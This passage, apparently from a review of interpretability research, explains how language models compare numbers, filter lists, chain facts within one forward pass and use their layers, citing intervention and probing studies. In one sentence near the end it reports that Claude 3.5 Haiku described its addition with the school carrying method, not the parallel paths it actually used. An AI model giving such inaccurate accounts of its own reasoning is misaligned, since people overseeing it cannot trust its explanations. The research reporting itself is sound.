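The main evidence comes from interchange interventions, which replace internal values in one run of a model with those from another. Hindupur and colleagues illustrate the method by copying values from a run on 60 and 10, where the answer is 60, into a run on 3 and 10. Qwen then answers 3 instead of the correct answer, 10.

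The answer 3 is wrong for both pairs. Qwen would output 60 if the copied values contained the finished answer, and 10 if they had no effect. An output of 3 makes sense if the copied values only mark the first number as larger and Qwen then retrieves the first number from the current prompt. The comparison therefore produces a position, first or second, and the model looks up the value afterwards. In one of the actual tests, copying values from a run on 99 and 61 changed the answer for 12 and 61 from 61 to 12.

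Some of the mistakes support the same conclusion. With 55 and 70 as the source and 55 and 33 as the base, replacing the whole vector at the second number's position made Qwen answer 30. Apparently it selected the second position, then copied a 3 from the first digit, which the researchers had not changed, and a 0 from the last digit, whose vector now came from 70.

The table shows the percentage of 400 test cases in which the whole answer became the predicted number. The columns show which of the two numbers differed between the runs.

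| What the researchers copied | First number differed | Second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the first number, at its own position | 94 | – |
| Both magnitudes, at the second number's position | 81 | 94 |
| Whole vector at the second number's position, after layer 14 | 82.5 | 11.5 (first digit alone: 98.5) |
| Result of the comparison, after layer 15 | 100 | 65 |

At the first number's position, copying a single direction gave the predicted answer in 94 per cent of cases, but replacing the whole vector, which includes that direction, did so in fewer than 1 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. Hindupur and colleagues found the direction with distributed alignment search, so its effect may partly be an illusion of the kind that Makelov and colleagues described, where a swap acts through a direction that normally doesn't affect the model's output. The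 rest of the vector may instead carry information that counteracts the swap. The search overfitted when it had only 16 examples, finding a direction that worked on all of them but on just 69 per cent of new pairs, so the researchers used 128.

The evidence is stronger at the second number's position. When the first number differed, swapping only the two magnitudes there worked almost as well as swapping the whole vector. One of the two directions is the one along which the vectors vary most, so it could not have been fitted to the swaps by a search. A particular attention head carries the first number's magnitude to this position, and particular neurons explain what happens to it next.

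The swaps used only numbers at least 10 apart with different first digits. Qwen also compares 41 and 42 correctly, but these experiments don't show how. The single-stage sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues failed on close numbers, so Qwen might need an additional mechanism to compare them.

### Why size and identity come apart

A much simpler network shows why a model might store a number's size separately from its identity. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a network with one attention layer and no MLP to output the running maximum, the largest number so far, at every position in a list. On lists of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000, the network was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

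Each number i has a learned vector E_i. The attention score between the current number q and an earlier number k is the product of their vectors, up to a constant. To pick out the maximum m, the network must score it above every other number, including q itself:

$$E_q \cdot E_m > E_q \cdot E_q$$

This is possible only if E_m is longer than E_q, so the vectors have to grow with the numbers. The most economical solution puts them all on one line from the origin, with 3 at 3p and 60 at 60p, for example, where p is a fixed direction. But then the output step can't tell them apart. It multiplies the vector it receives by a separate vector for each possible answer. The scores for 60p are exactly 20 times those for 3p, so the same answer comes out on top. (Adding a constant to each answer's score would get round this, but the network had no such constants.) Each vector therefore needs a second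 part:

$$E_i = a_i\,p + r_i$$

The first part, a_i p, gives the number's place in the order, and the second, r_i, identifies which number it is. In the trained network, p accounts for 70 per cent of the variation among the vectors, and a_i rises almost steadily with the number.

Suppose the list is 1, 40, 12, 55, 30, 90, and a researcher replaces all or part of the vector for 40 with the vector for 80. An ideal separation would give these outputs.

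| Part copied from 80 | Running maximum at each position |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 40, 40, 55, 55, 90 |
| Whole vector | 1, 80, 80, 80, 80, 90 |
| Order only | 1, 40, 40, 40, 40, 90 |
| Identity only | 1, 80, 80, 55, 55, 90 |

Copying only the order makes the network output 40 even after 55 has appeared. Qwen's answer of 3 is the same kind of error, because in both cases the model selects a small number based on another number's magnitude.

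The real network came close to this pattern, more so for identity than for order. Copying the identity part changed the number the network output at 92 per cent of the relevant positions and changed the order at fewer than 3 per cent. Copying the order part changed the identity at fewer than 1 per cent, but it made the altered number rank ahead of later, larger ones at only 40 per cent of the positions where it should have. Most failures occurred when the competing numbers were close together. Attention is then less concentrated on one number, and the identity parts can interfere with the comparison.

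A linear probe can predict numbers accurately without finding the direction the network uses to compare them. In this network, a probe predicted each number from its vector with an R² of 0.981 (1 would be perfect), but the probe's direction was about 78 degrees away from p, the direction that controls the comparison.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba trained this network for one task, and its design leaves it few other ways to compare numbers. When they based attention on the distance between vectors instead of their product, the dominant order direction disappeared. The network therefore shows that separating size from identity can be useful, but not that Qwen separates them for the same reason.

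### Three numbers and a flag for the largest so far

Hindupur and colleagues found that, given three numbers, Qwen records a yes-or-no flag at both the second and third positions for whether the number there is the largest so far. It does not seem to pass the running maximum itself from one position to the next here. Four short lists show how the flags determine the answer.

| List | Flag at the second number | Flag at the third number | Place of the largest |
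|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 7, 95 | no | yes | third |
| 7, 42, 95 | yes | yes | third |
| 42, 95, 7 | yes | no | second |
| 95, 42, 7 | no | no | first |

The largest number is at the last "yes", or first in the list if there is no "yes". The flags are present after layer 15. In layer 20, an attention head at the end of the prompt attends to the position of the largest number, and two directions in the residual stream then encode that position. Copying these two directions from another run had as much effect as copying the entire vector.

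Hindupur and colleagues haven't established how the head gets from the flags to a position. They suggest that the model may check the flags from last to first and stop at the first "yes", but they haven't tested this. They also don't explain how Qwen turns the position into the digits of its answer. At the third number's position, copying the second number's magnitude had little effect, so the third flag may not come from a simple three-way comparison there.

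These flags do reasonably well on the four tests of a stepwise solution. They are present, since a single direction separates "yes" from "no", and they appear in the right order, five layers before the position of the answer becomes clear. Copying a flag from another run shifts the model's scores for the possible answers, which is evidence that later layers use it. For three numbers, though, the researchers had to rely on these shifts because many of their swaps were too weak to change the answer. They also claim only that these parts are sufficient to influence the answer, not that Qwen would fail without them. The evidence is therefore considerably stronger for two numbers than for three.

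A program that reads the list from left to right would produce the same flags. ARC's recurrent networks also kept a running maximum, but their design left few alternatives. The causal mask probably encourages something similar in Qwen. But the flags need not depend on one another, and Qwen appears to compute them in parallel, in the same two layers, from the magnitudes of the numbers. So it works in steps from layer to layer, but without a separate step for each number.

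The method does not extend easily to the k-th smallest number. (This argument is the report's own.) For k = 3 and the list 42, 7, 95, 18, 63, a flag for "among the three smallest so far" would be "yes" at 42, 7, 95 and 18. The last three flagged numbers are 7, 95 and 18, but the three smallest are 7, 18 and 42. When the task is to find the maximum, a later "yes" always replaces the earlier one, but with k = 3, each "yes" after the third replaces the largest of the three numbers kept so far, so the model would have to compare sizes again. A flag for "third smallest so far" would not help either, since it would be "yes" only at 95, and the correct answer is 42.

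Hindupur and colleagues tested Qwen on lists of up to 20 two-digit numbers, with 200 prompts for each length, and describe it as very good at long lists, but they traced the mechanism only for lists of two and three. With three numbers, one head in layer 14 carries the first number's magnitude to the last number's position, and another carries the second's. If each earlier number needed its own head, a list of 20 would take 19 of the layer's 28 heads. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Qwen handles longer lists differently.

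One-pass selection becomes unreliable on much longer lists. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) tested whether three models from the newer Qwen3 family could find the largest of 100 or 1,000 numbers between 1 and 10,000. The models often failed, especially on the longer lists. The cause could be that attention spreads out as lists grow, as in the experiments of Veličković and colleagues, but wrong answers alone can't establish this.

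### Heads that filter a list by a condition

The reasoning tree for GPT-2 requires selecting a set, the k smallest numbers, rather than a single item such as the maximum. The best evidence that a pretrained model can select a set of items comes from lists of words. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied prompts such as "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by a request to find the fruit. Their main model was Llama-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta.

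An attention head compares a query vector from the position that collects information, here the end of the prompt, with a key vector from each item on the list. An item's score is high when its key matches the query. Sen Sharma and colleagues found heads, mostly in the middle layers, whose query encodes the condition "is a fruit" and whose keys encode what each item is. They call these filter heads.

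To test this, the researchers ran the model on one list with a request for a fruit and saved the attention heads' queries. They then ran it on a different list with a different request and inserted the saved queries. For example, if the second list is Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone and the request is for a vehicle, the normal answer is Scooter. With the "fruit" queries inserted, the heads attend to Peach, which should become the answer. Changing one head usually had too little effect because others could compensate, so the researchers changed 79 heads together.

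The table shows how often the item that met the transferred condition became the model's top choice from the list. The researchers had picked the heads using only types of object, such as fruit and vehicles.

| Condition | Success of the transfer |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

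The same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect. The success rate stayed near 80 per cent when the second list had seven wrong options. The two lists had no items in common, so the heads transfer a condition rather than a finished answer. The first list's "fruit" queries worked 80 per cent of the time even when that list contained no fruit. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for "fruit or vehicle", which worked in 65 per cent of cases.

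In another experiment, the keys of the fruit and another item were swapped with the "fruit" queries in place. The model then chose the other item in 78 per cent of cases, so the heads respond to the keys and not to an item's place in the list.

To measure how much the model depends on these heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues ablated them by forcing them to attend only to the start of the text, which cut off information from the list. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so its baseline accuracy is 100 per cent.

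| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the one matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

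Filter heads are thus essential for choosing an item but not for counting items or detecting one. This result and the transfers together are much stronger evidence than the pruning results for GPT-2, because they show both that the heads matter and what information the heads carry.

A model could name the first matching item in two steps, as in the reasoning tree, by picking out all the fruit and then taking the first. But it may not separate these steps. Queries from the "first" and "last" tasks did not transfer well to other tasks, and Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the condition may be entangled with the rest of the request. A single query could encode "the first fruit", and the head might then find the answer without first picking out all the fruit.

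A bigger difference is that a peach is a fruit on any list, while whether 42 is among the three smallest numbers depends on the other numbers, so the query would need a cut-off worked out from that list. A fixed condition such as "below 118" would be far easier, and it would produce the attention to low numbers that could account for much of GPT-2's membership score. Filter heads therefore make that explanation more plausible, although Sen Sharma and colleagues tested no conditions about size.

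### Marking items in advance

If the request comes before the list, Llama-70B mainly uses a different method. It can check each item as it appears and store the result at that item's position, so at the end it only has to find the marked item. Transferring filter-head queries between such prompts almost always fails.

Sen Sharma and colleagues first removed these marks by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the request came first, but stayed at 96 per cent when it came last. In a second experiment, they planted a mark on an item that did not meet the condition by taking its vectors from a prompt in which it was the right answer. They made sure no other item carried a mark. They also replaced the vectors at the end of the prompt with those from a third request. When they did this in the early layers, the model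 chose the marked item regardless of both requests. With the request at the end, planting a mark had almost no effect.

The mark is a convincing intermediate result, and it passes a demanding swap test: when the researchers plant a false mark, the model gives the wrong answer that the mark predicts. But the filter heads remain partly active when the request comes first. When the researchers took queries from these prompts and inserted them into prompts with the request last, the transfer worked about 40 per cent of the time. So one model can have two methods for the same task, and the order of the prompt affects which one dominates.

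In Hou and colleagues' experiments, each GPT-2 model has its value of k encoded in its weights, so the selection condition is fixed before the list begins. Such a model could mark low numbers as it processes the list, but it could not identify the three smallest until the list ends, because they depend on every number in it.

### Ranks, medians and a gap in the research

Other studies confirm that pretrained models represent order, though most provide less evidence about how the models use it. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that a smaller Qwen model places the digits 0 to 9, and words from "tiny" to "gigantic", in order along roughly straight lines. The pattern was weaker for the months, as expected, since they form a cycle. These are probing results, so they are relevant only to the presence test.

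Language models can encode which of two numbers is larger and still often give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. After the model had processed both numbers, a linear probe identified the larger one more than 90 per cent of the time. The models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised the models' accuracy by 3.22 percentage points, leaving most of the gap between their answers and the probe's.

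*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on questions such as which US state has more people, and found a direction that tracks an item's rank. Erasing that direction made direct answers less accurate, while erasing a random direction had little effect. This is evidence that the model uses the rank direction when it answers directly. Accuracy after written reasoning did not suffer, so the model must have been able to reach those answers without it. The three-number account of Qwen2.5 has no such removal test, but the ranks in the Qwen3-32B study come from stored knowledge, not from a new list.

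*The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) comes closer to describing a stepwise process. It proposes that Google's Gemma-3-12B lists the members of a known set in three phases, in which it retrieves the members, sorts them and selects the next one to write. These phases resemble the sort-and-index procedure, but the evidence is a correlation between the model's internal states and the members' usual order, and recalling a familiar order is easier than working out a new one.

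No published study appears to have traced how a pretrained language model finds the median or the k-th smallest number in a list. Work on these tasks has examined only the models' answers. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at finding medians changed when each number came with a name attached, even though the underlying problem was the same. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem, including finding the median and the second-largest number.

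Such a study could start from the swaps that worked on Qwen, but it would need more than three numbers. The median of three numbers is the one that is neither the largest nor the smallest, so a model could find it with two sets of running flags, without ranking the numbers. With five numbers, removing the largest and the smallest leaves three candidates that the model would still have to compare.

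## Multi-step reasoning in large models without written steps

On other tasks that seem to need several steps, large language models can chain facts within a single forward pass, and the best now manage about four or five steps. This makes the two steps claimed for GPT-2 plausible. But large models also combine partial results in parallel, and their intermediate results don't always appear in the expected order, so the claim can't be assumed true.

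### Replacing Texas with California

In the clearest example of multi-step reasoning, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could recall a stored association between Dallas and Austin.

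The researchers broke the model's internal values down into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, and traced how the features influence one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score for "Austin".

To test the middle step, the researchers switched off the Texas features and switched on the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". Substituting Georgia gave "Atlanta", and British Columbia gave "Victoria", although some replacements had to be stronger than others to work. The method can also change the operation instead of the fact. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the study, reports that replacing the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym" made the model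 complete "the opposite of small is" with "little".

Hou and colleagues did not try this kind of swap on GPT-2. One weakness of the swap is that Sacramento is also the right answer to the Oakland prompt, so the result would have been the same if the copied features had contained that answer. This is unlikely because the researchers copied features for the state and not for its capital. A stricter test would take the California features from a question with a different answer, such as one about the state's largest city. If the model still answered "Sacramento", it must have combined California with the request for a capital.

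The model also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so it used a remembered link and a two-step chain at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their example shows that such chains exist but not that they are common.

### Remembered pairs and invented facts

Remembered links are a problem for any study that relies on answers alone. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year first, or it could answer "United States" because its training text often mentions that country with the actress or because the country is a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting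 point and answer might have appeared together in training. The selection task avoids this problem because a random list of 16 numbers is practically certain to be new.

Researchers can also exclude remembered pairs by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. Success in the mixed case is strong evidence of chaining, because no training text could have linked the invented fact to the answer. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret, because brief extra training might store a fact in a way that lets the model recite it but not use it as a second step.

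Models learn this skill slowly from general training on text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested them on two-step questions about birth years, which required the model to work out who a second person was without naming that person. With no other text in the prompt, every model answered at least 99.1 per cent of the one-step questions correctly. On the two-step questions, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent. Most models scored close to random guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage. These results are no reason to think that GPT-2 could not learn two steps. It is far smaller, but Hou and colleagues trained it on nearly a million examples of a single task.

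When a model answers a chained question correctly, its intermediate results may not come before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They used only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also recall each separate fact. To find out what a vector encoded, they copied it into another prompt and had the model continue the text. The table shows the average earliest layer, out of 32, at which Llama 3 produced each name. The vector for the first intermediate item came from the end of the question's subject, and the one for the answer came from the end of the whole question.

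| Steps in the question | First intermediate item | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

When a question takes two steps, the intermediate item becomes readable in an earlier layer than the answer, as expected, but when it takes four, the answer becomes readable before the first intermediate item. *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that early layers recall many likely answers from the question's wording and that attention in later layers selects among them.

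An early answer may also be a lucky guess. A question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers, and selecting correctly answered questions favours those where the first guess was right. The model might still need the intermediate facts to confirm that guess. So the reversed order is evidence against a strictly sequential chain of facts, but it doesn't rule out later steps that depend on earlier ones.

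### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is closer to selection, because the model has to compute a result from numbers it has just read. The method taught in schools is stepwise. For 36 + 59, a student adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1 and then adds 1, 3 and 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds two numbers using two paths, neither of which depends on a carried 1. One path estimates the sum at somewhere near 92. The other handles the last digits, with features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favour answers ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

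This method works in parallel, but it still produces two intermediate results, the estimate and the last digit, before the model combines them. Under the definition used for GPT-2, the method counts as stepwise if later layers use these two results, even though it doesn't follow the steps a person would write down. GPT-2 might likewise combine a rough estimate of where the fourth smallest number should lie with finer comparisons between numbers in that region. It would then work in steps without forming the set of the four smallest numbers.

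Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table for arithmetic. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the input and raise the scores of a group of answers. One neuron might respond when the result falls in a certain range, and another when it leaves a certain remainder after division by some number. The right answer gets the highest score because several of these neurons raise it at once. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell most on problems with that pattern, which is good evidence that the model uses those neurons.

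The two paths in Haiku fit this description fairly well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark later found a more orderly calculation in several mid-sized models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), they report that these models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position in repeating cycles, including a cycle of 10. On a circle with ten marks, 36 is at mark 6 and 59 is at mark 9. Turning by 6 marks and then by 9 makes one full turn plus 5 marks, which gives the last digit of the sum without a separate rule for each pair of digits.

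These accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one rule among many or one of the parts that read an answer off the circle. To decide between them, researchers would have to know whether the same calculation covers all pairs of numbers or different neurons handle different ranges. Neither account needs a separate carrying step, which is consistent with Sutter and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B lost almost no accuracy when they deleted the directions that seemed to hold the carry.

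The heuristics view is a serious alternative to the reasoning tree for selection. A collection of rules such as "the answer is probably between 100 and 130" and "a listed number just below this one is a better answer" could be highly accurate on random lists. It should also produce characteristic mistakes on unusual lists, such as lists of consecutive numbers. GPT-2 has not yet been tested on such unusual lists.

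### Whether harder questions use later layers

If a model works through a problem in steps, a longer problem should need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this effect, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and did not find it.

Their main measurement starts by skipping one layer for the first part of a text, so that the next layer receives the vectors unchanged. They then measure how much this alters the work of later layers on the rest of the text. The average effect of skipping layer l is its importance, e_l. From these they calculate a depth score:

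$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

In a three-layer network whose layers have importance 4, 2 and 2, the score is 14/8, or 1.75. If a harder problem changed these to 2, 2 and 4, the score would rise to 2.25. Csordás and colleagues compared maths problems at several levels of difficulty, and also compared factual questions with different numbers of steps, using 20 examples of each kind. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

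In another test, Csordás and colleagues overwrote the vector for a single token after a given layer with an uninformative average. If the answer stays the same, it no longer depends on what later layers read from that position. If a model worked through a chained calculation step by step, the numbers for the last steps should matter until later layers than the numbers for the first. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. Csordás and colleagues concluded that models process everything with a fixed amount of computation instead of breaking a problem into parts, solving these and combining the results.

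The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A model can complete a short chain within a fixed range of layers, as Haiku does when it goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Longer chains may also need very little extra depth. In the analysis by Tian and colleagues, going from two steps to four takes at most one more attention layer, which would be hard to detect in a model with 80 layers. The depth score also excludes a layer's effect on the token the model is currently producing, so it largely omits a last step that takes place at the position that outputs the answer, as the final step in GPT-2 would.

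Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar result in the Qwen2.5 models. They looked for the layer at which the network stops removing information from the residual stream and starts reinforcing what is already there. In the 64-layer model, this was layer 43 for everyday sentence completion and layer 46 for both primary-school maths and difficult contest problems. But their measures are not very stable. For one small model, a different measure put the change at layer 20 for sentence completion, layer 1 for primary-school maths and layer 24 for contest problems.

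In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argued that these tests were too loose to detect the effect because they defined difficulty broadly and averaged over many tokens. In their own task, the model had to name a family relationship in one word. For example, given a short story in which Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, it had to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". They used chains of up to ten relationships and converted the vector at the last position into a prediction after every layer.

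In several of the larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on shorter stories began to rise several layers earlier than accuracy on longer ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The researchers also copied vectors between versions of a story that differed in one relationship, and found that models generally used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain of relationships was longer. This experiment used at most 30 stories for each setting, so the details of its results are uncertain.

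*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that on multiple-choice questions, early layers narrow the prediction to the permitted letters and later layers select one. This resembles narrowing a list to its k smallest numbers and then selecting from them, but the permitted letters are the same for every question, whereas the k smallest numbers change with each list. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing middle and deep layers damages reasoning in particular. This shows that reasoning depends on those layers, but it does not show that they carry out successive steps.

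The results for specially trained networks are more relevant to GPT-2. Csordás and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch on maths used later layers for later steps. A Llama model that they had only fine-tuned did not do this in most of the examples they examined. Curth and colleagues trained several sizes of GPT-2 on 1,000 family stories. When they updated all the weights, accuracy rose in later layers for longer stories. When they made only small adjustments to the attention weights, answers became readable at about the same depth for every story length.

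Hou and colleagues mostly updated all of GPT-2's weights and trained each copy for one task, so their networks are more likely than a general-purpose model to have spread a calculation over many layers. But when Curth and colleagues tested stories with 11 to 15 relationships, their fully trained networks did worse, while those with small attention adjustments kept their accuracy. They suggest that a network that already uses all its layers on familiar lengths has none left for longer ones. If so, working in steps can itself cause failure on longer inputs.

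The eight GPT-2 networks for different values of k allow a similar test. If they remove the smallest remaining number at each layer, the answer should become readable about seven layers later for k = 8 than for k = 1. If they narrow the list in parallel and then take the largest remaining number, the delay should be much shorter. The published scores do not include the layer where each network's answer first becomes readable, but this would be easy to measure.

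### How many steps current models manage

Behavioural studies can show how much a model does before it writes anything, but they can't identify its method. Ryan Greenblatt tested this kind of reasoning in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026). Models had to answer immediately when asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt chose kinds of question with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be correct less than 5 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the prompts that worked best.

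| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On questions with four steps, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't turn off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

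Opus 4 and Gemini did best when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without this filler, Gemini's scores were 46 and 18 per cent. The filler contains no information about the answer. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps in a forward pass. The large gain therefore suggests that depth was not the only limit on Gemini's performance.

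A further comparison separates the effect of recalling more facts from the effect of adding dependent steps. Gemini added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, with 89.0 per cent accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its accuracy fell to 36.0 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.7 and 7.3 per cent. A model can retrieve the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The second set of questions used a slightly different mix of facts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

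Newer models can do more reasoning steps without writing them down. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions in one group identified a city in different ways but ended with the same three tasks: recall the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

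| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer, so a tendency to guess a particular element can't explain why accuracy falls as the chain grows. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, which is too few to distinguish 70 from 62 per cent but enough to distinguish 100 from 20. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The whole test had 24 prompts, and Subramani calls it unsystematic.

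The limit is much higher when the prompt contains the facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake on 1,000 questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent. Recalling facts from memory must therefore be a large part of the difficulty in the other tests. Astra may not have taken ten successive steps, though, because a transformer can join separate parts of a chain in parallel. In theory, five attention layers are enough for ten lookups.

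The same post estimates that tasks Astra completes half the time without written steps would take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate depends on ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, which the researchers assumed Astra would always fail. One reader objected that this assumption was not reasonable. Without the imaginary tasks, the estimate was 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. Astra also solved 77 per cent of the competition maths problems but only 31 per cent of the sudoku puzzles, so its abilities are too uneven to describe well with a number of minutes or steps.

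Astra may owe some of its ability to an unusual design. Press reports describe it as a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that this adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would. Subramani suspects that looping is especially useful for chains because the model gets several chances to retrieve a fact stored in its early layers. An ordinary network such as GPT-2 can't return to an earlier layer while producing a token. If it finds the smallest number in layer 3, it has to learn the same operation again in layer 4 to find the next smallest there. This makes repeated removal harder for GPT-2 to learn, and is a reason to expect it to use a more parallel method.

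### What written steps add

Written reasoning removes this limit, because each written token brings another forward pass through the same layers. Much of the improvement from reasoning training seems to come from these extra passes. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that had learned to write long chains of reasoning, and found that the reasoning versions showed no significant increase in the share of layers used for each token.

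Written steps are easier to inspect than internal values, but they may not describe what happened inside the model. Anthropic reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, after answering 36 + 59, explained the answer with the school method of carrying the 1, not the two parallel paths it had used. When a model writes steps before its answer, later tokens can depend on them, but training doesn't necessarily make those steps efficient or even sensible.

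In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simple task. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task reliably in one forward pass for chains of every length. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing out points along the way. Training rewards the model only for a correct final answer.

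One network that earns nearly the full reward moves forward along the chain one point at a time. Another usually steps backward but almost never strays to the other chain, so it also reaches the correct end eventually. If it stepped back three times as often as forward, except at the first point, where it can only go forward, it would need an average of 112 written steps to get from the first to the last point of a five-point chain. The first network needs four. Making backward steps even more likely would increase the average without limit and without reducing the reward. A researcher who knew only that the model was trained to give correct answers could not tell which procedure it had learned.

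Training nevertheless favours one of the two procedures. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that their simplified one-layer network learns to move directly along the chain if enough of the training examples start close to the end. The network then also succeeds from starting points farther away than any in training. If such easy examples are too rare, learning takes impractically long as the chains grow. Experiments with Qwen models on maths problems were consistent with this result. Because both procedures received the same reward, the mix of easy and hard examples determined whether the network learned an efficient one, much as it determined whether Ye and colleagues' graph networks learned to follow links.
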